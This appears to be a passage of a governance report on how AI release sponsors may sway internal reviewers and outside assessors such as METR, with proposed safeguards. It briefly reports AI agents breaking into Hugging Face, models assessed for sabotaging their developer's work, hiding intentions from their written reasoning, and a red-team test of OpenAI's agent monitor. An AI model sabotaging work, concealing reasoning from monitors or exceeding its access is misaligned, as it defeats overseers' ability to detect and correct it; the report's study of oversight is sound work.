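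Some of the new controls don't depend on anyone's approval. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes monitors that automatically stop a job if a model in training reaches the internet. Under the September guidelines, training also pauses if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. A sponsor can't prevent an automatic stop by persuading a reviewer, but can still try to influence the people who set its triggers beforehand or decide whether to restart afterward.

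### David Robinson's complaint

On 3 October 2026, five days after OpenAI published the guidelines, departing employee David Robinson argued in The Atlantic that the company's deeper problem was its culture, not a missing rule. He said that hurrying from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

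He also objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models gradually, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wants AI companies to work to the standards of nuclear power plants.

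OpenAI rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). He pointed out that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards in place. This is a substantial reply, because a company that would do anything to keep to its schedule probably wouldn't have paused. But it doesn't answer the complaint about haste in ordinary launches, when nothing has yet gone wrong.

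Robinson saw that haste up close because he had to finish a report each time. His essay doesn't show that anyone pressed a reviewer privately, but haste has much the same effect as the extra reading effort in the example of the three vetoes. If leaders have two days for a safety case that needs two weeks, they will rely more on whichever colleague has read it. In the example, the approval rate rose from 62% to 75% when reading took more effort, although the training run, the leaders' starting views and the number of vetoes stayed the same.

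Fear would make matters worse. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote to its oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected breach, and the company promises to investigate. But people may still hesitate to use it to report a mere doubt, such as unease about a test in which everybody followed the procedure correctly.

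### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the decision to two officers. Under the May 2025 version, staff wrote up a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. The scaling officer runs the policy day to day, approves training and release decisions under it, and receives reports of breaches. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024. He and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, are founders of the company.

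Kaplan's two jobs give him technical knowledge that a non-voting adviser might lack, but they also make him less detached, because as chief science officer he helps build the models he reviews. Two founders who have worked together for years can learn each other's views without canvassing. In the terms of the hidden-profile experiments, most of their information is probably shared, so the second signature may add little information to the first.

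The policy partly compensates by giving the board more than the decision. Under the 2025 procedure, if the two officers decided to go ahead with a release, they first had to share the underlying report and the feedback they had received from staff and outside experts with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. A staff member's written concern that a test was too easy could therefore reach the board even if the two officers disagreed with it.

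The timing of the feedback weakened this. The officers would generally ask for feedback to improve future methods, though the policy said they would probably ask for it before deciding when the stakes were high. Feedback that arrives after a decision can still help with the next model, but it can't change the decision. The directors and the trust also didn't have to approve a release. They had the information and the standing to object, but they would have had to do it quickly.

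Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, moved the evidence into broader risk reports that the company publishes every few months. A pilot in 2025 showed how staff could challenge such a report. One group at Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and the alignment stress-testing team, which looks for weaknesses in safety arguments, reviewed it separately. Anthropic published both documents, together with an outside review by METR. The internal reviewers broadly accepted the report's conclusion, but readers could see where they found its reasoning weak.

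Published criticism is harder to soften in private than a comment in a shared draft. The reviewers also knew that outsiders would judge their work, and the Chinese evidence suggests that public dissent can help a careful director's career. But a company chooses which internal reviews to publish, and the Fed's history suggests that people who expect publication may argue more frankly elsewhere. The stress-testing team also works for Anthropic, which gives it access that outsiders lack but also means that the company rewards its members.

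The 2025 policy also let employees report possible breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, promised protection from retaliation and provided a way to take a complaint about that officer to the board. Anthropic also committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These are good protections for someone who believes that the company has broken its policy, but they are less suited to a reviewer who has only heard that both officers are comfortable and is unsure whether reopening the question would be welcome.

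Anthropic's published policy, like OpenAI's, covered reports and decisions but not conversations. It did not prevent a release lead from talking to the two officers while staff were writing the report, or from finding out what would satisfy them. Some of these conversations must be useful, since an officer who wants another experiment should ask for it early. But an officer who has spent a month shaping the report is in the same position as the FDA staff who helped write Biogen's case.

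### Review councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on councils more than on named officers. Its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* says that when a model reaches a warning level, an appropriate governance body reviews the response plan. It lists three candidates: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Such a body must also find the safety case adequate before a model with a dangerous capability goes on general release. This appears stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because the council approves rather than advises. But the framework doesn't specify which council decides in a given case, how its members vote, or what happens if two councils disagree. A sponsor with any say in the choice of council would have a simple way to influence the result before the meeting.

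### A delayed release and a divided staff

In autumn 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest public sign that an internal review can block a release. Newsradio 600 KOGO reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Because the delay had a downside for OpenAI, it is better evidence of real scrutiny than published procedures are.

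What happened before the announcement is unknown. The Safety Advisory Group may have examined the tests and recommended a delay that leadership didn't want. Or Jain's team may have told the sponsor weeks earlier that the model would fail, and the formal review only confirmed it. If so, private contact worked in favour of caution, but the same habits could also settle an approval before the formal review, and outsiders would see only a launch.

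Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

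Axios did not put a number on "many", and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than those who don't. Still, the report makes the silence about reviewers' views harder to accept. If a large share of the people who work on these models doubt that anyone can release them safely, some of the official reviewers probably do too. Like the directors of struggling American companies, an adviser at OpenAI or Anthropic could wrongly think she is almost alone in her doubts, particularly if she hears about her colleagues' views mostly from the team that wants to launch.

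## Outside assessors and the terms they negotiate with AI developers

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the launch team for promotion and may find it easier than an employee to voice a doubt. But the developer controls the model, the test logs and the staff who could explain them, so the two sides have to agree on what the assessor may examine and publish before work can start. This negotiation is private contact between a sponsor and a reviewer, and it can decide much of the finding before anyone runs a test.

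### Six terms to settle

Suppose the invented company asks an outside group to assess its new model. The release lead could propose terms that each sound reasonable but favour approval:

| Term | A choice that favours approval |
|---|---|
| Scope | The group tests whether the model helps to make pathogens, but not whether it can hack |
| Access | It gets the finished model with refusals switched on, and no logs |
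| Time | It has five working days, or starts after the release |
| Confidentiality | It may not use anything an employee mentions in conversation |
| Payment | The company pays, and will soon choose next year's assessor |
| Publication | The company may edit, delay or block the report |

An assessor could accept all of these terms, test competently and truthfully report that it found no serious danger, but readers who didn't know the terms would be misled.

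Scope matters most when the assessor's job is to check what the developer has already claimed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. The developer then picks the question, as the FDA did when it asked its panel to set aside Biogen's failed trial. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses and publish evidence on them.

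Timing also limits what an assessment can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, when the model was already in public use. In both reviews, METR based some of its confidence on the absence of major incidents since the release. That is sensible evidence, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model. METR tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Updates*.

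Payment is the easiest of these terms to fix. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. METR took no payment for its latest work at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from funders. But a well-funded assessor still needs the developer to grant it access for the next assessment.

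A right to block publication can distort the published record. Suppose an assessor carries out ten reviews and finds serious faults in three. If the developers block those three, readers see only seven favourable reports. But if readers know that ten reviews took place, they will wonder about the missing three. Permission to announce a review is therefore valuable even when the developer can veto the report. METR had that permission during a review in spring 2026, when Anthropic could still veto publication.

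METR accepted weaker terms for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. None of the four could veto the public report, which is an improvement.

### How METR's questions exposed an error

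METR publishes detailed accounts of how it works with developers, so its dealings with Anthropic show how these terms work in practice. METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report from August to October 2025. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the report, a draft of its internal review and sample test data. A small METR team could discuss these materials with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

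METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One concerned the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them, and its written reasoning would then be useless as a warning. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

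This is a strong example of private contact fixing a proposal. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would probably not have known to ask. METR also left the corrections to Anthropic, so it avoided the joint authorship that compromised the FDA's review of Biogen's drug.

METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen those answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and others privately. This was a good design, but METR completed only one interview before it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the company's, but a single interview provides only limited reassurance.

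An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. In between, Anthropic fixed many of the issues and responded to some in conversation or in writing, and METR added new ones. METR deserves credit for disclosing the earlier totals, but they don't show which objections disappeared because Anthropic changed its report and which because its staff persuaded METR to drop them.

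### Two versions of the same review

In 2026 METR found a better way to show what had changed, by publishing two reviews of the same Anthropic report. The first assessed the report as received, and the second allowed for the corrections METR expected. METR told readers to prefer the first. It did this in March for a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026) and again in May for a report on whether the same model could automate research and development (METR 2026).

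The May review shows why both versions matter. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish employees who thought the chance was 40% from those who thought it was 1%.

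Five of the 16 did not choose that lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

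Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can mislead even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose three employees misread the question and sounded too worried, while three others misread it and sounded too relaxed. The follow-up would correct the first three answers but not the others, so the final count would understate employees' concern. A release lead who revisits only the reviewers who said no would introduce the same bias.

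In its original review, METR listed the misreported survey as a significant issue. In the updated version, it had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, because it expected the company to correct the sentence. Someone who read only the update's executive summary could have missed the error. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

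Anthropic made no redactions to this review and let METR publish it. That counts in the company's favour, but an assessor who knows that the developer could block a report may still word it more gently from the start, and comparing drafts won't reveal criticisms left out of the first one. METR said that in future it wanted publication review to cover only redactions.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

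METR's most ambitious work at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

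Test scores alone support a wide range of estimates of the recent speed-up. METR's main calculation, based on Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities, suggested that scores had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. An outsider would want to see the other evidence METR used before choosing between these readings.

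METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made these cuts because the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers".

If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing details that speed it up would make things worse, which is a serious reason to withhold them. But the same details are also very valuable to Anthropic commercially, so safety and commercial interest would lead it to make the same cuts, and readers can't tell how much each one mattered.

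METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are much better than an unexplained gap, because readers know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. They help less with interpretation, because METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and readers can't judge whether METR read a document correctly just from knowing that it exists.

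### The disagreement over the August risk report

METR could state its main conclusions freely, including one that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

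The dispute was over how Anthropic described the speedup of its research in the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a less certain private version that METR was allowed to read. The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

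The public sentence may have been literally true, but it implied a margin that the private figures didn't support. METR could point this out only because Anthropic showed it the private version and did not stop it from publishing the criticism. In this case, deep access made the assessor more critical of the developer, at least in public.

On 10 November, five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have hastened the announcement, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had other reasons to be careful about what it told investors.

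Over this first year or so, METR gained more access and more freedom to publish, but its readers got less of the evidence. METR judged the redactions to Anthropic's 2025 report relatively small and justified on balance, and Anthropic made none to the May review. By November, readers were missing most of the best evidence. Some of this was probably unavoidable, since an assessor that sees more confidential information has more that it can't publish.

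In October Anthropic set out terms for a team that would work in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. The right to redact "any non-public information" in the November assessment seems broader, perhaps because that work began in August, before the October terms.

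Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't remove examiners whose questions it dislikes. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

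After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. Their August report revealed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The investigators called their work "brief".

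In late July, METR had published the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need. When an assessor does this before reporting, readers can compare that list with the access the assessor eventually gets. The August report also had an appendix on methods, though it left out the prompts and code. Cotra, who worked on the report, told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That would hardly have been true of METR's November work at Anthropic.

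It was harder for OpenAI to refuse access after an attack that outsiders already knew about. An assessor who asks to look for an undiscovered fault has less leverage, because the developer can avoid embarrassment by refusing.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The embedded programme that followed in November disappointed critics, mainly because its scope was narrow and it limited evaluators' ability to talk to staff and read Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, NPR reported. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

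Both descriptions could be accurate. An assessor may examine one system in great depth and still miss what an employee would overhear at lunch. If a company must approve each contact in advance, assessors will mostly talk to people whose work they already know about, and they are less likely to find an engineer who thinks a test is too easy.

OpenAI also has a process for giving assessors a company statement about something they learned informally. This can keep a mistaken rumour out of the final report, but it also lets OpenAI choose how to describe a problem that an employee may have put more bluntly. Readers could judge the statement better if the assessor published its question beside it.

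OpenAI will redact confidential information before the assessors publish. The company points out that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, which is a fair excuse for a limited first attempt. However, "employee-like" was a poor description of that attempt.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Informal contact with assessors was publicly disputed in October, shortly after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues argued that close communication with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism.

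Korbak said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

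OpenAI gave a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

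The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed about a separate project on monitoring and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. An outsider would need to see the rules in force that summer and the disputed messages to judge these claims, but neither the letter nor OpenAI's statement quotes them.

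OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such contact. A company that can't trust its employees with secrets will show assessors less, and a leak about a security weakness could do real harm. An employee who deals with an assessor every day may also start to take the assessor's side, as some FDA staff came to see Biogen's data the way Biogen did.

The researchers are right, however, that assessors learn through close contact with employees. METR found the error about training pressure in 2025 because it could ask Anthropic's staff follow-up questions. That exchange followed agreed rules, with named participants, a shared channel and a nondisclosure agreement, so it doesn't show that employees should decide for themselves what to share.

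Unclear rules about what employees may tell assessors may do more damage than strict ones. An engineer who knows that she may discuss test results but not model designs can talk freely within that limit. If she has seen colleagues lose their jobs for reasons she doesn't understand, she may stop talking to assessors altogether. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and could easily show this by publishing such rules.

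METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have thought a personnel dispute was none of its business, or it may have worried about losing access to OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell which from its silence. The relationship did not end immediately. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

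### Government testers

Governments also test models, often under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, The Decoder reported. That August the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Because the agreements were voluntary, the institute's testers had some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with the developers.

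A government centre doesn't need a developer's money, and its staff may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit would never see. Congress can also demand its records, as it did with the FDA's. But officials may also want a model released quickly, for example to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and they can keep their findings secret for national security reasons.

According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also made a broader pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Such a general pledge doesn't settle what the evaluators may see, how long they have or who can edit their report.

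The White House has discussed another framework with the companies it covers, but has not published it. Those companies know a lot about testing their models, but they also have reasons to prefer easy tests. Federal agencies hold private talks before they propose a rule too, but they then publish the proposal and take public comments. While a framework is unpublished, people outside the talks can't see what the companies asked for and have nothing specific to object to.

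### Telling help from dependence

The clearest evidence that continued access affects assessors' judgement comes from METR's own *Frontier Risk Report*. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Sometimes it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

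An assessor is usually right to leave out a weak and irrelevant claim, but it has to decide what counts as weak, and it may demand more proof for criticism than for praise if criticism could end its access. One reader commented below METR's report that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures is a reason to trust it more.

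That may have become less true since September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to give outsiders access, so shutting out a well-known critic would now embarrass them. But they can still favour one assessor over another. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to several other organisations. A wider choice of assessors could add expertise, but it would also make a difficult assessor easier to replace.

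Readers can't listen to the conversations between an assessor and a developer, but some disclosures would help them to distinguish useful contact from dependence:

| What the assessor discloses | A sign of useful contact | A sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Its first findings and every later change, with reasons | New evidence answered an objection | A criticism became milder although the evidence stayed the same |
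| What it asked to see and what it received | Talks led to more precise requests, which the developer met | It stopped asking for evidence it had called essential |
| What the developer redacted, and whether the assessor objected | It explains why each kind of redaction was justified | It accepted large redactions without giving its own view |
| Which reviews began and how each ended | It published them or gave a reason for stopping | Reviews ended without explanation after critical findings |

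None of these signs is conclusive. An assessor might soften a sentence because the first draft was unfair, or stop asking for a document because it found a better one. The reasons for changes therefore matter as much as the list of them, and they should be specific enough that the developer's employees could tell if they were false.

METR's paired reviews come closest to the first row, because readers can compare its judgement of the original report with its judgement after the expected corrections. But METR showed Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, before it finished both versions on 27 April. If a conversation in those weeks led METR to drop an objection, that objection may appear in neither version. METR could let readers check for this by publishing the March list, with any redactions marked, beside the two reviews.

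## Safeguards for an AI risk review and how to test them

METR's disclosures help outsiders judge an assessment after it is over. An AI developer can act earlier by setting rules for the days before its own reviewers meet. Eight safeguards could let a sponsor repair a proposal without learning or influencing how reviewers will vote. Almost all the evidence for them comes from other kinds of committee. All of them take time, and a sponsor in a hurry can evade each one.

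### Sealed judgements

Each reviewer reads the file and writes down a judgement before discussing the proposal with the sponsor or colleagues. A clerk who doesn't work for the sponsor keeps the judgements sealed until everyone has finished. At the invented company, the fifth reviewer would then have written down a view before the release lead's Friday message arrived, and anyone could have checked later whether that view had changed.

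Research grant panels do something similar. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the reviewers assigned to an application, usually three, submit critiques and preliminary scores before the panel meets. The panel discusses the stronger applications, and then every member without a conflict of interest gives a final score.

In *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) convened four mock panels of experienced NIH reviewers to score the same applications. Comparing scores from before and after discussion showed that agreement increased within each panel but decreased between panels. Each panel seems to have settled on its own view, because the panels should have moved closer together if discussion had mainly brought out the applications' real merits.

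In *Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals* (2012), Fogelholm, Leppinen and colleagues had two separate panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no more closely than simple averages of the scores their reviewers had given beforehand.

These results are a good reason to collect and keep early scores, since discussion may make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. They don't show that the early scores were right, because nobody knew the correct answer. A grant panel ranks many proposals, whereas a risk committee may need to find one fault in a single proposal. Discussion could help more with finding a fault than with ranking.

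Sealed judgements take reading time, and they may make reviewers stubborn, as people in the hidden-profile experiments stuck to their first preferences. Reviewers can probably revise a probability more easily than a yes or no, so the form could ask how likely the release is to be safe enough, what the best reason to refuse it is, and what evidence is missing.

Sponsors can evade the seal by meeting with reviewers before the file exists, and reviewers can evade it by writing "no concerns" without opening the file. Requiring reviewers to cite the test results they relied on makes the second kind of evasion harder.

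### The same file for everyone

All reviewers should get the same file at the same time, including failed tests and raw logs, so that the sponsor cannot choose whom to brief. The sealed judgements identify the most sceptical reviewer, who should get priority for extra tests and the team's time, because in Caillaud and Tirole's model it is safer to follow a sceptic than an enthusiast. That reviewer can circulate questions and test results immediately, but should wait until the meeting to share a conclusion.

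A file shared with everyone can still mislead them all. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes a safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the decision-maker then receives it. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well.

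Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what people have already decided. They also object that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests run just before release. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and test flights are only part of the argument for their safety.

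If they are right, a reviewer's file should cover both how the team trained the model and how the finished model behaved. Final test results alone would not have revealed the training problem that METR's questions exposed at Anthropic in 2025.

Requiring five reviewers to read the whole file takes five times as much reading time as requiring one. A sponsor can also defeat the rule by making the file so long that nobody finishes it. Reading it then takes so much effort that reviewers follow each other instead. A page limit on the main argument would help, with the logs attached for anyone who wants to check a claim.

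### Contact logs and the US ban on private contact

A contact log records who spoke to which reviewer, about what, and what they handed over. US law has two models for private contact with decision-makers, one that bans it and one that allows it if people disclose it.

The ban is in section 557(d) of title 5 of the US Code, which the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces. It applies when an agency must hold a formal hearing, and it has four main parts:

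- People outside the agency who have an interest in the case may not contact decision-makers privately about its merits, or knowingly get someone else to do so. Decision-makers may not contact them privately either.
- A decision-maker who receives or sends such a message must put it on the public record, along with any reply. For a conversation, this means writing a memo of what people said.
- If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require it to show why it shouldn't lose the case or suffer some other disadvantage.
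- The ban begins no later than the agency's notice of the hearing. For anyone who learns beforehand that the notice is coming, it begins then.

The last part would catch a release lead who rushed to see all five reviewers the day before the review opened. The penalty also looks well chosen because it puts the proposal itself at risk. A sponsor who cares mainly about the launch date would take a possible two-week delay more seriously than a reprimand.

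But this ban covers only outsiders, and a release lead works for the same company as the reviewers. US law separately bars agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on the decision, except openly as witnesses or counsel. A developer that copied only the rule for outsiders would leave its own launch team free to lobby the reviewers privately.

A complete ban would also have prevented the invented company's useful conversations about the pathogen test and the monitoring.

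### The communications regulator's disclosure rule

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the US, also bans private contact by default, according to eCFR's *Restricted proceedings*. However, it treats most of its rule-making as "permit-but-disclose". *Permit-but-disclose proceedings*, also in the eCFR, requires anyone who privately argues a case to decision-makers to file a memo within two business days. The memo must list everyone who took part and summarise all the data and arguments, usually in more than a sentence or two. Any document shown at the meeting also goes into the file. FCC staff can ask for corrections and should report repeated violations to the agency's top lawyer.

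Until 2011, the FCC required people to file a notice only if they had presented something new, so somebody could make the same argument to five commissioners in turn without filing anything. *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) extended the duty to every such conversation, because other parties and the public need to know that the meetings are happening. Canvassing by its nature adds no evidence, so under the old rule the release lead would have had nothing to report for Thursday or Friday.

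The FCC considered banning private contact in these proceedings but decided against it. It said the conversations gave it valuable information on complex technical questions, and that a ban would make it harder to respond to new issues. It also rejected recording every conversation as impractical.

The rule becomes stricter shortly before a vote. The FCC typically publishes its agenda seven days before a meeting, and starting the next day, outsiders may not lobby on the listed items. The agency calls this a "period of repose". Commissioners and staff can still request information, but whoever supplies it must file a memo the same day, and others may reply by the end of the next business day.

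The rule exempts proceedings with only one party, so that party and the FCC can talk freely and disclose nothing. This exemption makes sense if the main worry is unfairness to an opponent, but it would make the rule useless to an AI developer, because a release review normally has a single sponsor. A company that copied the rule word for word would have an empty log, and it needs to know whether conversations influenced its reviewers even if there was no opponent to complain. Its log should also include any conversation in which a reviewer learned another reviewer's position.

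The paperwork takes little time. The FCC estimates that each notice takes 45 minutes and that all notices together take 25,875 hours a year, which implies about 34,500 notices. At that rate, the release lead could have written up her five conversations in under four hours. Lost candour may be a bigger problem, since an engineer who would admit a weak result informally may hesitate if the admission goes into a file.

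People can evade a log by writing vague entries or by talking elsewhere, as the Fed's governors seem to have done once their meetings became public. Having the reviewer confirm each entry would help with vagueness. It would also avoid leaving the record to the sponsor, which is what the FDA did with Biogen. To find missing entries, the clerk can ask each reviewer before the vote whether anyone has mentioned a colleague's position to them.

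### Advisers, the chair and a session without the sponsor

Advisers without a vote can help a sponsor fix a proposal early, as they do for many ethics boards, without revealing how any reviewer leans. They have to be paid, and they may know too little about an unusual model to find its worst fault. They can also undermine the reviewers' independence if they pass on reviewers' views, for example by telling the release lead that only the security reviewer still needs convincing. Advisers therefore shouldn't see the sealed judgements. They should add a note of their advice to the file, so that reviewers can see which faults the team knew about and what it did about them.

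The chair should not be the person who makes the final decision. Members who know what the decision-maker wants may hold back, as some apparently did under Greenspan at the Fed. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) presents an economic model in which letting a leader decide reduces self-interested argument and often produces better decisions than a majority vote. Giving someone else control of the discussion may improve decisions further, because it guarantees members a chance to be heard.

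An executive can reasonably make the final decision on a release if someone else chairs the review meeting. This is a theoretical result, and nobody appears to have tested it on a risk committee. The arrangement takes another senior person's time, and it achieves little if the executive chooses the chair every year or tells the chair beforehand which outcome they want.

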